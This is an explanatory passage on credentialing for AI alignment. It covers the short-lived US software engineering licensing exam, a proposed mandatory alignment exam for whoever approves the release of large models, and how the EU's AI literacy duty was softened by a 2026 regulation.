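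**Licensing.** American engineers who offer services to the public usually need a state licence, which requires them to pass exams. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a licensing exam in software engineering. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) helped develop it with the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA and the Texas licensing board, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). When NCEES announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, or about 16 a sitting. NCEES policy is to review any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row.

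According to IEEE-USA, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass the general Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which covered material many competent software engineers had never studied. The larger obstacle was surely that almost nobody needed the licence. An alignment exam would fail in the same way unless a law required somebody to pass it, for instance the person who approves the release of a very large model. That law would address the objection that only a few people matter. But examiners would have to agree on much more than a few hours of basic material, and legislators would have to stop companies from moving the approval to another state.

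The European Union has tried a mild legal duty on companies and has already weakened it. The AI Act originally placed a duty on companies concerning their staff's "AI literacy", and national authorities oversaw compliance, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this obligation and having governments encourage literacy instead. Parliament refused, and the published law kept its compromise almost word for word, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

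The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in effect since late July 2026, requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

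The regulation gives the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. A firm that uses a chatbot to answer customers had the same basic duty as the company that trains the chatbot, and legislators relaxed the duty for both. A duty to teach alignment could avoid that problem by covering only the companies that train the largest models, which can afford the teaching and whose staff most need it. It would also have to state what those staff must be able to do. Alignment is most likely to enter the European rules through the common objectives that the board has yet to write, but companies will be free to ignore those objectives as long as they take some other measure.
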